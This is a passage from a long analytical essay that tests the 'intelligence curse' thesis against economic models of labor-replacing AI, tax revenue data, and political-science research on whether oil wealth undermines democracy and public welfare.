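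Drago and Laine cite this paper as showing that wages plummet "by default". That overstates the paper's findings, since wages end up rising in two of its four scenarios. But labor-replacing AI, as Drago and Laine define it, rules out those two scenarios, so the paper supports their claim if such AI arrives.

Korinek and Suh answer the common objection that new technology has always created new jobs by arguing that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for a chatbot was a new job, but its tasks are deciding what you want, typing, reading and judging the result. If machines can do each of those tasks, they can do the new job as soon as it exists.

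Society might also keep some jobs for people, such as priests and judges, even when a machine could do them. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more doubtful about the value of having a human do the work. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI knew them perfectly, never tired and matched the world's best therapists. His argument is persuasive for therapy, where people mainly want to get better, but less so for judging, because many people would object to a machine sentencing them however good its judgments were.

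Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts and design, need not. Restrepo shows that if AI can in principle do all work and computing power keeps growing, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Output then approaches (leaving out a bounded contribution from supplementary work that people keep)

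Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everybody's work, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. A person whose work would take h units to replace earns at most A × h. Workers together receive no more than H / (Q + H) of income, which falls toward zero as Q grows. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but it pays even less than A × h. If it paid more, somebody would automate it.

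Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, work as they used to and earn their old wages. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A real zone would also need land, energy and equipment, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of these inputs, and that even if it didn't, wages and land rents combined would rise. But a rise in the combined total would be little help to workers who own no land.

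The apparent conflict between Restrepo's result and Korinek and Suh's comes mostly from their different starting points. Restrepo compares the final wage with the wage in an economy with no computing power, like the first row of the table. The final wage of $50 is no lower than the wage in that row, but it is far below the $250 that workers earned when machines could do 16 tasks. Today's workers already use a great deal of equipment, so their wages could fall further than the proof suggests.

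Workers' pay also depends on what is holding automation back. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and only the software is missing, each new program can displace people immediately, and workers take a pay cut when machines can do the last of their tasks.

A shortage of computing power could delay the fall in the labor share for some time after AGI exists, because the machines have to be built before they can earn most of the world's income. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second in 2023, and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By that measure, the world's computers were equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, far too few to replace several billion workers. The comparison is crude, since the stock of chips has grown since then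 and good software may need far fewer operations than a brain does for the same job.

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reach the same conclusion from the history of inequality. They argue that capital and labor have always needed each other. A carpenter gets little from a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate capital, each piece earns less and workers earn more. This has helped keep capital's share of income in rich countries between 20% and 40%. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labor in the US economy. Trammell and Patel expect capital's share to rise to 100% once robots can use the hammers, but they add that labor's share could increase if labor remains a bottleneck for some important goods.

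So the evidence from past technology is against premise 2, and Trammell and Patel accept that. Their forecast depends on AI breaking the pattern and, as the blogger Zvi points out in *Dos Capital*, on people continuing to own the capital.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht doubts that capital would pile up without limit. Investors add machines only while the return covers wear and tear and leaves enough to make saving worthwhile. A shortage of land could push returns down. Fast progress also makes last year's AI obsolete, and investors want a higher return to make up for that loss. This is a good objection to the claim that labor's share of income would fall to zero, but it matters much less for wages. If nobody found it worthwhile to own more than 900 machines in the example, the labor share would stay at 10% and the wage would still be $50.

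Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, give a stronger reason to doubt that the collapse is close. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which could be done remotely, and physical work, which requires a physical presence and includes surgery and classroom teaching. Intelligence work is a large category, since about 60% of workers could work remotely at the height of the Covid pandemic. But each kind of work depends on the other. Better control software makes a car factory more efficient only up to the mechanical limits of its machines. Beyond that point extra intelligence adds very little, which Kording and Marinescu call "intelligence saturation".

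In their main simulation, automating intelligence work first raises wages because the economy produces more, then lowers them as people who lose those jobs crowd into physical work. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, output grows enough that wages rise throughout the automation of intelligence work and then level off. They set some of the model's parameters only for illustration, so the shape of these wage paths is more informative than the size of the changes.

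These models differ mainly on whether there will always be some essential work that machines can't do. If there is, workers can remain scarce and wages can grow with the economy. Otherwise, the cost of a machine caps the wage, and the labor share can fall toward zero. Kording and Marinescu assume that robots improve much more slowly than software, so their model describes a period before AI fully replaces labor. Drago and Laine also expect robots to come later. The open question between them is how long that period will last, and it could be long enough to matter a great deal to people working now.

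### What would happen to tax revenue?

Governments depend heavily on taxing wages. The research organization RAND estimated that taxes on wages supplied 66% of US budget revenue in 2024, according to a Bloomberg article summarized by the Russian site 72news.ru. In the average OECD country, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in roughly half of tax revenue, while corporate tax brought in 11.5% in 2022, according to Drago and Laine.

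Governments also tax work more heavily than profits. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, notes that tax makes up about a third of the cost of employing someone in the OECD. If an AI does the job instead, the money becomes profit or higher share prices, which governments tax far less.

Suppose a country has a national income of $1,000 billion and taxes income from work at 30% and income from capital at 15%. These rates are invented, and the example leaves out sales taxes.

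| Labor share | Tax from work | Tax from capital | Total | Part that comes from work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $180bn | $60bn | $240bn | 75% |
| 30% | $90bn | $105bn | $195bn | 46% |
| 10% | $30bn | $135bn | $165bn | 18% |

Revenue falls by nearly a third between the first row and the last. The government could make up the loss by raising the tax on capital to about 23%. If AI made the economy 45% larger, the existing rates would bring in as much as before. So a collapse in the labor share need not bankrupt the state, provided it can tax the owners of AI.

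Drago and Laine expect office jobs to go first, while the very fast growth that could pay for a universal basic income would have to wait for general-purpose robots. In the meantime, a government could lose wage tax revenue and have more unemployed people to support. Drago and Laine add that US Social Security, which is funded by payroll taxes, was already on course to run out of money in 2033.

But the intelligence curse is mainly about the last column, the share of revenue that comes from work. A government that gets 18% of its revenue from work loses much less by neglecting workers than one that gets 75%. In that way it would come to resemble an oil state, even if it had plenty of revenue.

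This step has a gap, though, because whether schooling pays for itself depends on how much it raises the pupil's earnings, not on the labor share. If schooling costs $10,000 and brings in $18,000 in extra tax, the state gains $8,000 whether its total revenue is $200 billion or $20 trillion. In Restrepo's model, the labor share can fall to almost nothing without wages falling. People also earn more if their work would take more computing power to replace, so teaching a valuable skill could still pay. The revenue motive disappears only if AI shrinks the gain in earnings from schooling, which is a stronger condition than a shrinking labor share.

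Fast growth could weaken the motive in another way. If AI investments earned 10% a year, a government would have reason to discount future taxes at a similar rate. At 10%, the future tax in the earlier schooling example would be worth about $1,700 today, compared with nearly $8,000 at 3%. A government concerned only with financial returns would buy data centers instead of building the school, even if the pupils would earn as much as ever.

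Many countries might not get the AI revenue. Wossnig simulates a country, modelled on Britain, that uses foreign-owned AI, and assumes that it pays the owner about an eighth of its national output in licence fees. Ordinary corporate taxes miss most of this money because it leaves the country. Such a country would be more like an oil importer than an oil exporter. Its government would lose part of its wage taxes without gaining any rents, and would still depend on taxing what its own people and companies earned. Drago and Laine's argument fits best in countries where the AI companies are based, or whose governments find a way to tax foreign ones.

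"The Intelligence Curse" proposes testing for the curse by whether state revenue comes to look like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of Congo, but countries with similar revenue sources can treat their people very differently. Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from resources, yet living conditions in the two countries are far apart. Ireland has recently collected about a quarter of its tax revenue from corporation tax, much of it from a few American multinationals, and it still funds its schools. The test could also miss a real change, because the tax people pay when they sell shares in AI companies at a profit often counts as personal income tax. A government could come to depend on AI while its accounts still seemed to show that it lived on its citizens' incomes. A better test would track how much revenue comes from wages.

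### What has happened so far?

In the third quarter of 2026, US workers in nonfarm businesses received 53.0% of output, the lowest labor share since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The share fell 1.6% in a year, or a little under one percentage point, according to *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) from FRED, the Federal Reserve's economic database. A broader measure from the Commerce Department put pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

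Most of the decline in the labor share happened before AI could do much office work. *A new low for American workers* (Popular Information, 2026) puts the share at 63.9% in early 2000, and Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, puts its average since the start of 2020 at 55.5%. GDN Online attributes the long fall to weaker unions, offshoring of manufacturing, automation and, possibly, AI in recent years. Quarterly figures also change as new data come in. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated the share for the second quarter of 2026 at slightly below 53.0%, the figure it now reports as the record low.

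Pay has not collapsed. Real hourly compensation rose by 1.0% over the year to the third quarter, while productivity rose by 2.1%. Workers are getting a smaller share of a larger total, as several of the models predict for the early stages of automation. The same thing happens when companies raise their profit margins for other reasons, so these figures don't show whether AI is replacing anyone.

The job market shows little sign of mass replacement either. The Tribune reports that employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026 and laid off 1.6 million, both about the same as the month before. But these totals don't separate junior jobs from senior ones, so they could hide the freeze on entry-level hiring that Drago and Laine expect first. In April 2025 they wrote that AI was already shrinking the intake of junior analysts at some companies, but a few employers cutting back is weak evidence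 about the whole economy. In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if the share of people employed in intelligence work falls. A shift of workers from offices into physical jobs would therefore be an early warning, and it could appear while total employment was still steady.

The tax figures are too old to show whether AI is having an effect. The OECD average is from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and RAND's estimate is for 2024. A falling labor share should eventually reduce the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, but a change of one percentage point a year would be hard to distinguish from the effects of changes in tax law and swings in the stock market.

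Students might react before most employers do. Falling enrollment in computing degrees could be an example of the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If total enrollment held up, though, students would be choosing other subjects rather than giving up on education. Cuts to employers' spending on training, or to government spending per student, would be stronger evidence for premise 2.

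## Does oil make countries less democratic?

Suppose AI income did replace taxes on wages as governments' main source of revenue. Drago and Laine conclude that most people would then lose power. No government lives on AI yet, but dozens have lived on oil, and political scientists have argued since the early 2000s about what that did to their politics. Some of the disagreement comes from running together three claims:

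- Oil prevents democratization. An autocracy with oil is less likely to become a democracy than a similar one without it.
- Oil prolongs autocracies. An autocratic regime with oil survives longer against every kind of challenger, including rival autocrats.
- Oil destroys democracies. A democracy with oil is more likely to turn into an autocracy.

The first two differ because one general can overthrow another, ending a regime without bringing democracy any closer. If oil only helped rulers stop such coups, it would prolong autocracies without preventing democratization.

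The forecast that autocracies with labor-replacing AI will succumb to the curse requires only that such income keeps autocrats in power. The forecast for democracies requires a bigger change, because voters who can now dismiss their government would have to lose that ability. The relevant oil evidence for that forecast is therefore about democracies that broke down.

### Ross's test and its three mechanisms

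Until 2001, most of the evidence came from case studies of the Middle East. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using annual data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. It measured oil by fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, and democracy by the Polity score, a standard rating of how a country chooses its leaders and limits their power, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. The analysis compared each country's score with its fuel exports five years earlier, controlling for its income, previous score, Muslim share of the population and OECD membership.

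In the main model, each extra percentage point of GDP in fuel exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.03 points lower. A country whose fuel exports were worth half its GDP would therefore score about 1.5 points lower than a similar country with none. The pattern held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for other commodities.

Ross proposed three mechanisms and found at least limited support for each:

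- The rentier effect: the government keeps taxes low and hands out jobs and favors, so people press less for a say.
- The repression effect: the government spends oil money on security forces that can put down popular movements.
- The modernization effect: growth that comes from oil does not bring the social and cultural changes, such as wider education, that usually help democracy along.

Later research has supported the repression effect least. *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World, 1960–1999* (2004), by the political scientist Benjamin Smith, found that oil made regimes more durable but that repression did not explain why. Drago and Laine rely heavily on surveillance and drones to explain why people could not resist, and oil states offer little precedent for that. The modernization effect also applies poorly to rich countries, which already have educated populations,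 although AI could shrink their middle class.

### Could Venezuela have been Denmark?

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made the best-known attack on these results. They argued that comparing countries assumes Venezuela would have developed like Denmark if it had never found oil. Adjusting for income and region, in their view, only changes the comparison to an imaginary Denmark that is poor and in Latin America. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008), a draft of their 2011 article, they proposed comparing each country with itself before and after it had oil.

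Fixed effects are the usual way to do this. A country fixed effect gives each country its own baseline, which absorbs its constant features, such as its colonial history. A year fixed effect absorbs whatever changed everywhere at once, such as the end of the Cold War. Here are two invented countries on a democracy scale from 0 to 100. One strikes oil between the two dates.

| | Before | After | Change |
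|---|---|---|---|
| Country that strikes oil | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Country without oil | 60 | 90 | +30 |

With country and year fixed effects included, oil seems to have lowered the oil country's score by 20 points. That country scores 60 points below the other at the later date, but 40 of those points were there before anyone found oil, and the country fixed effects remove them. The oil country's own score rose by 10, which makes oil look beneficial until the year effects account for the other country's 30-point rise over the same years.

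The 2011 article covered 163 countries from 1800 to 2006 and modeled how much each country's Polity score changed from one year to the next. With both kinds of fixed effects, an extra $1,000 of oil income per person was associated with the score rising about 0.06 points more the following year, on a scale of 0 to 100. That difference is tiny, but a curse would make it negative. Haber and Menaldo also looked separately at each of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, and found signs of a curse in 8, signs of a blessing in 19 and no clear pattern in the other 26. Ross had acknowledged in a footnote to his 2001 article that his result lost statistical significance with country fixed effects.

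Fixed effects don't rule out reverse causation. A weak government with urgent bills and little confidence in its own future may pump its oil as fast as it can, or let foreign companies search everywhere for more. In that case, bad government causes the oil income. Haber and Menaldo cite Sudan and other African states that have let China look for untapped oil throughout their territory.

One way around this is to find changes in oil income that the government did not cause. Kristopher Ramsay used natural disasters elsewhere in the world, which move the oil price without directly affecting a distant producer's politics. Among 48 oil producers between 1968 and 2002, Ramsay found that higher oil income still led to lower democracy scores. Haber and Menaldo were not persuaded, because the biggest exporters often respond to a price shock by changing how much they pump, and so partly cause the change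 in their own income.

Ross gives a simpler answer to the reverse causation objection in his later review of the literature. Companies avoid drilling in countries with bad governments, and rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometer as developing countries or the former Soviet Union. If politics affects oil production in this way, autocracies should produce less oil than their geology would allow, which would make a curse look weaker than it is. Reverse causation is therefore a good objection to early measures such as exports as a share of GDP, which bad government can inflate, but a weak one to studies that use the value of oil produced per person.

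### What changed in the 1970s

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined Haber and Menaldo's data to see whether oil had the same effect throughout those two centuries. For most of that time, countries produced very little oil. In 1918, Mexico became the first to produce at least $100 worth per person, in 2007 dollars. Four countries produced that much in 1949, and 49 did in 2006.

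Governments also received little of the money at first, because a few large Western companies, nicknamed the Seven Sisters, kept most of the rents from oil in non-Western countries until the late 1960s. In the 1970s, nearly every oil exporter in the developing world seized the companies' assets, and others forced the companies to accept terms that were better for governments. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

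The effect on democracy appears only after this change. The table gives the chance that a country became a democracy in a given year. Oil producers are countries with more than $100 of oil income per person.

| Period | Oil producers | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.74% | 1.67% |
| 1981–2002 | 1.56% | 3.70% |

Over the 22 years of the later period, those rates imply a 29% chance of becoming a democracy for an oil producer and a 56% chance for another country. For countries with more than $500 of oil per person, the yearly rate was 0.74%, or about 15% over the whole period.

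The oil producers' rate hardly changed between the two periods, while the other countries' rate did change as a wave of democratization spread through Latin America, eastern Europe and parts of Asia and Africa. So oil seems to have protected autocrats from a pressure that brought down others. When there was little such pressure, oil made no visible difference. Nathan Jensen and Leonard Wantchekon found something similar in 46 African countries, where reliance on resources began to matter only after 1990, when the end of the Cold War set off reforms across the continent.

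Andersen and Ross then reran Haber and Menaldo's model, allowing the effect of oil to differ after 1980, and found that it turned negative. The size of the effect depends a good deal on the year they choose for the break. In one version, a rise of about $2,600 in oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the break came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. They think both figures are too low because the model averages over democracies and autocracies. Even so, they estimate that oil accounts for only about 4.5% of the variation in scores among autocratic oil producers after 1984.

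They also found a mistake in the survey of 53 countries. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, which Haber and Menaldo took as evidence against a curse. But countries without oil moved much further toward democracy, like the second country in the invented example.

Nationalization is still a guess about the cause, and Andersen and Ross say they can't prove it without better data on when each government took control. Oil prices also jumped in the same decade, and either change would have raised government revenue. If nationalization was the cause, oil rents protect a government only once it controls them, which complicates any comparison with privately owned AI companies.

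### Which countries produce the result?

Autocracies publish fewer statistics than democracies, and most researchers drop any country and year with a gap in the data. Lall shows how much this matters in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*. Gaps in Ross's 2001 data removed 42 of 157 countries from the analysis, and autocracies with little or no oil, which are evidence against a curse, were especially likely to be missing. Gaps in Haber and Menaldo's data instead removed evidence for a curse by excluding 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that had never become a democracy.

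Lall filled each gap in the data with several plausible values estimated from the rest, ran the analysis on each completed version and combined the results. Ross's original estimate shrank to about a fifth of its size and was no longer distinguishable from zero once Lall allowed for differences between regions. Haber and Menaldo's weak evidence that oil helps democracy also disappeared. The negative effect after 1980 remained, and in Andersen and Ross's main model it grew by more than a third. Filling in this much data takes a lot of estimation, but it is hard to see why that would weaken both of the rival results and strengthen the one in between.

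Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that whatever curse exists is overwhelmingly a feature of the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think the smallest of these create survivorship bias, because oil may have helped determine which tiny monarchies became countries at all. A sheikhdom without oil was more likely to be absorbed by a larger neighbor, so it doesn't appear in the data as a separate country. The ones with oil survived and each counts as a full country, so oil and monarchy appear together more often than they otherwise would. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they no longer find evidence of a curse.

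They have a point about the numbers. Eleven countries in Haber and Menaldo's data produced more than $500 of oil per person in 1970, and six of them were Gulf monarchies. Elsewhere the record since the early 1980s is much more varied:

- In Latin America, oil producers became democratic.
- In Africa, most made some progress and then stalled or slipped back.
- In Southeast Asia, some producers, such as Indonesia, became democracies while others remained firm dictatorships.

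Smith and Waldner attribute these differences to the institutions and social coalitions behind each regime, which oil did not create. They even suggest that oil has recently helped new democracies become stable in some places.

Thad Dunning offers an explanation for Latin America that could also apply to AI. Where wealth is very unequal, rich people resist democracy because they fear that poor voters will tax them. Oil money gives voters something else to spend, so the rich have less to fear. If AI income were large enough and the government could collect it, it might reassure the owners of other wealth in the same way, but not the owners of AI, who would be the ones paying. Haber and Menaldo also suspect that Dunning's statistical result is spurious.

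Oil also tends to make countries richer, and richer countries are more often democratic. Michael Herb estimated how poor oil states would have been without oil and how democratic countries at that income usually are. He concluded that oil's net effect on democracy was negligible. Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad used a different method and found that oil's harm to democracy was larger than the benefit from higher income.

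On balance, the claim that oil prevented democratization after about 1980 has good support as an average across the world. But that average depends heavily on one region, and the claim is weakest for smaller producers. In Ross's chart of 104 countries that were once autocratic, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy between 1960 and 2008, but many countries with some oil and less income from it did. An AI economy would presumably bring in far more than Mexico's oil, so the richest producers are the relevant comparison, and there are few of them.

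### Do autocrats with oil last longer?

The evidence is better on this question. Ross reports several studies in which oil helped autocratic regimes and individual rulers stay in power. One found that resource rents helped leaders avoid revolutionary threats and survive those they faced. Anar Ahmadov's meta-analysis pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies on oil and democracy more broadly and found a negative effect that was robust and not trivial.

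Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes came closest to separating oil's effect on the survival of autocratic regimes from its effect on democratization. They studied 280 autocratic regimes in 140 countries between 1945 and 2010. Countries with more oil on average were less likely to become democracies. When oil income rose within a single country, though, the clearest effect was a lower risk that another dictatorship would replace the current one. The within-country result is harder to attribute to history or culture, and it supports the claim about survival more than the claim about democratization.

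A country's level of oil wealth predicts how long its autocracy lasts, but a year-to-year rise has no consistent effect. Ross suggests that rulers need years of high income to set up ways of distributing it and to save for a crisis. In Brazil, oil windfalls helped mayors and their parties stay in office for only one election. A ruler with a steady and growing income from AI would be more like a Gulf monarch than like one of those mayors.

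*Energy Transitions and Political Transformation* (Baehr 2026) tests whether losing oil rents loosens autocrats' grip on power. It uses the American shale boom, which added a great deal of oil to the world market and cut exporters' income for years. It compares changes in governments that were more and less exposed to the shock, much as the invented example compares two countries. The more exposed governments made narrow reforms that protected public services from cuts and limited how much insiders could take for themselves, but they did not liberalize broadly. Baehr attributes the reforms to fear of unrest.

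This finding counts against the hope that an autocracy would open up if its AI income fell. It is more encouraging about the power motive, because these governments had less money and still spent it on the public out of fear that the public could threaten them. That is closer to the example of Oman's clinics than to a ruler who neglects people as soon as their taxes stop mattering. But Drago and Laine expect AI to remove that fear, and the finding doesn't show what governments would do without it.

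### Can oil bring down a democracy?

Of the three claims, this one matters most to Drago and Laine's forecast for rich democracies and has the least support. In Ross's review, some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find that it makes no difference, and a smaller group finds that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms poor ones. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) found no effect of windfalls on the political system in democracies.

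In Kevin Morrison's version of the optimistic view, money from outside the tax system stabilizes every kind of regime. A democracy can use it to cut taxes on the wealthy, and a dictatorship can use it to spend more on the poor, so each pacifies the group most likely to overthrow it. When Lall filled the gaps in Morrison's data, which had left out 82 countries, the result held for dictatorships, but in democracies revenue from state-owned companies made a collapse slightly more likely.

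Ross's 2012 book, *The Oil Curse*, also found that oil made democracies more likely to fail, but only after 1980. The effect was barely statistically significant in countries with incomes below $5,000 per person and not significant in richer ones. However, Lall's tables show that the estimated effect was about the same size in both groups. The estimate for richer countries was much less certain because rich democracies hardly ever collapse, so the data show little about whether oil puts them at risk.

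Comparing countries before and after they find oil is a more direct test. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti did this in a 2019 article and found that oil did little harm to democracy in countries that were already democratic. Norway is the usual example. So it seems to matter whether a country becomes democratic before it finds oil. Most countries with leading AI companies would be better placed by this measure because they are already democracies, though China is a large exception.

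Guyana is a harder test because its democracy was insecure when ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015. The country has about 800,000 people, and its GDP per person has tripled since production began in late 2019. Oil already provides over 37% of government revenue. In December 2018, the government lost a vote of no confidence. The constitution required an election within 90 days, but the government delayed it for more than a year. After it lost that election, officials altered the count, and the president took five months to concede.

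Swenson and Schmoll (2026) conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil did not cause this. They interviewed 11 politicians, diplomats, officials and experts, most of whom blamed older problems. Guyana's voters divide along ethnic lines, the party list with the most votes takes the presidency, and both main parties have a poor record of accepting defeat. A former auditor general told them that "oil or no oil, the problem would have been the same". Swenson and Schmoll also looked for Ross's mechanisms. Police spending had grown more slowly than the budget, and public employment had risen only from 22% of the workforce in late 2017 to 23% in early 2021.

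Their case against a simple curse is convincing for the crisis of 2018 to 2020, most of which happened before any oil money arrived. It is less convincing as a forecast, because the employment figures stop about a year after production began, and the government has since raised the limit on what it can take from the oil fund and given out cash grants of $1,000. The expectation of oil money could also have contributed to the crisis. In the model by Robinson, Torvik and Verdier, politicians fight harder to keep an office that is about to become very valuable, and in 2020 Guyana's politicians knew that the money was coming.

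Ellis Goldberg and colleagues found that American states with more oil and coal had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor, even though private firms owned the industry. These states were still democratic, since voters could remove a governor.

Israel's natural gas is a more worrying case. In a guest post, *Can Fossil-Fuel Wealth Weaken Even Strong Democracies?* (Adipudi, 2026), Ariel Paz-Sawicki describes research with Lior Herman on what followed the large gas discoveries of 2009 and 2010. They identified 32 former public officials who went to work for the gas industry, including three competition commissioners. Owners of the gas fields had stakes in or business ties with the two leading television channels and several newspaper groups. The state raised taxes on the gas in 2011, but in 2015 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu overrode the competition commissioner, who wanted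 to break up the gas monopoly. Several regulators who had opposed the government's deal with the gas companies lost their posts.

The companies used their money to influence the people who were supposed to regulate them, and this didn't require a state that lived on rents. It is easier to imagine AI firms doing the same in a rich democracy than to imagine its government no longer needing taxes. But Paz-Sawicki and Herman offer their account as a hypothesis, and Israel's democracy was under strain for several other reasons, including the occupation and rising ultranationalism.

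Drago and Laine could reply that AI, unlike oil, would replace a democracy's soldiers and officials too. They may be right, but the history of oil can't confirm it, because oil never made a whole population dispensable.

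## Do resource-rich states neglect their people?

The evidence on oil and democracy doesn't settle how oil states treat their people, because a government can refuse people a vote and still vaccinate their children. Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently two autocracies with similar resource income can treat their people. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, put rents in both countries at a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had one ruler for decades. Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman from 1970 until he died in 2020, and Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979.

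In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same years, but was still above the sub-Saharan average of 89.

These are different measures. Child mortality normally counts deaths before the age of five and infant mortality only those before the first birthday, so a like-for-like comparison should make Equatorial Guinea look even worse. But 263 would be an extraordinarily high infant death rate even for 1971, and Eibl and Hertog may have mislabeled a figure for under-fives. A bigger problem is that Equatorial Guinea had little oil income until the mid-1990s, so its government was poor for most of the period. Obiang can fairly be criticized for the later years, when children were still dying at a higher rate than in neighboring countries even though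 Equatorial Guinea had far more money than most of them.

### When do rulers share the money?

Eibl and Hertog accept the formal models' prediction that an oil ruler who feels safe will keep most of the money, but add that a ruler who might lose everything has a reason to give some of it away. Oil income lets the ruler pay for both soldiers and clinics without taxing rich allies. In the schooling formula, the threat raises v, the value of a person's political support, and oil income makes the cost easier to bear.

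In this theory, only an organized mass movement that wants to take over the central government has this effect. Better hospitals do little to satisfy separatists, who want independence. A ruler can buy off elite plotters one at a time, which is much cheaper than building a health service.

The theory came out of Omani history. Oman found oil in the mid-1960s under Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, who hated debt and refused to spend the new money on his subjects. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defense, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schools bred rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." By then, rebels in the southern region of Dhofar had adopted Marxism and aimed to liberate the whole country, and a second movement soon began to organize in the north. In July 1970, Qaboos overthrew his father with British backing.

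The number of schoolchildren in Oman rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year. Between 1970 and 1973, the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Qaboos also kept funding the army, and as late as 1975 he was spending 45% of a much larger budget on defense and security. By 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

Oman had received oil income for several years but built hardly any schools until the ruling family thought it might fall. In confidential reports, British diplomats described Qaboos as convinced that development was necessary for stability. Those diplomats were also pressing for development themselves, which makes Oman an unusual case. However, Eibl and Hertog find a similar pattern in the other Gulf monarchies, including some with no colonial power or palace coup. In 1967 the ruler of Dubai approvingly quoted King Faisal of Saudi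 Arabia as saying that revolution comes from poverty. Bahrain is a partial exception. Its rulers were spending more than half their budget on health and education by 1964, but unrest kept returning.

To test the theory more widely, Eibl and Hertog used expert ratings of whether a movement outside normal politics posed a substantial threat to the regime. For each oil-rich country that faced such a threat, they built an artificial comparison country out of countries that did not, choosing the mix so that it had followed the same path as the real country beforehand. The gap that opened between the two over the next 15 years is their estimate of the threat's effect. "Oil-rich" here means at least $500 of oil income per person. *From Rents to Welfare* gives these averages:

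| Outcome | Oil-rich, threat to central government | Oil-poor, threat to central government | Oil-rich, separatist threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access to health care (0–4) | +0.25 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Equal access to schooling (0–4) | +0.22 | −0.09 | +0.36 |
| Primary enrollment (points) | +9.7 | −5.9 | −8.9 |
| Secondary enrollment (points) | +15.0 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

On the two access scales, 0 means that at least three-quarters of people lack decent basic care or schooling, and 4 means that fewer than 5% do. After the threat to the central government, all four measures improve in oil-rich countries and none improve in oil-poor ones. The rise in secondary enrollment is the most impressive result, because secondary schools are expensive and foreign donors have rarely paid for them.

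The samples are small, though. The secondary enrollment figure comes from nine threatened oil states and the primary figure from seven. The results for separatist movements cover only three to five countries, which may be why they include both the largest gain in access to schooling and a large fall in primary enrollment. The main result is also clear only for left-wing movements, perhaps because those movements demanded redistribution. A ruler threatened by a movement that wanted religious law might respond differently.

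Eibl and Hertog also did not test whether oil rulers who face no threat do less for their people than rulers without oil. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's expectation that such rulers will form narrow kleptocracies, and use it to explain why many rentier states are poor. But Eibl and Hertog borrowed that expectation from the formal models as a premise, so it can't serve as evidence for those models.

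### Would a frightened ruler's generosity last?

Drago and Laine accept that Gulf rulers built welfare states under threat of revolt, but they give three reasons not to rely on the same thing happening with AI. One is that the threat doesn't break the curse, because the ruler still has no other incentive to care about people. That is true, but a child in Muscat gets the same vaccine whatever the sultan's motive, so the motive matters only if the benefits would end once the ruler no longer feared revolt.

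"The Intelligence Curse" argues that a regime which buys people off can always go back to repressing them. Oman's history is evidence against this. Its left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government kept providing generous services for decades. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programs are hard to withdraw because cuts give opponents a cause to rally around. Baehr's study of the shale boom is also evidence against the paper's claim, since the governments hit hardest by the boom protected public services while their income was falling.

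Rulers' fear of unrest may have faded without disappearing. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs and the Saudi king announced more than $100 billion in new spending. Rulers can also cut benefits carefully. Gulf governments have since introduced new taxes and reduced some subsidies, and *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) found in survey experiments that Qataris rank their benefits in a clear order. A ruler who knew that order could start by cutting the benefits people would miss least.

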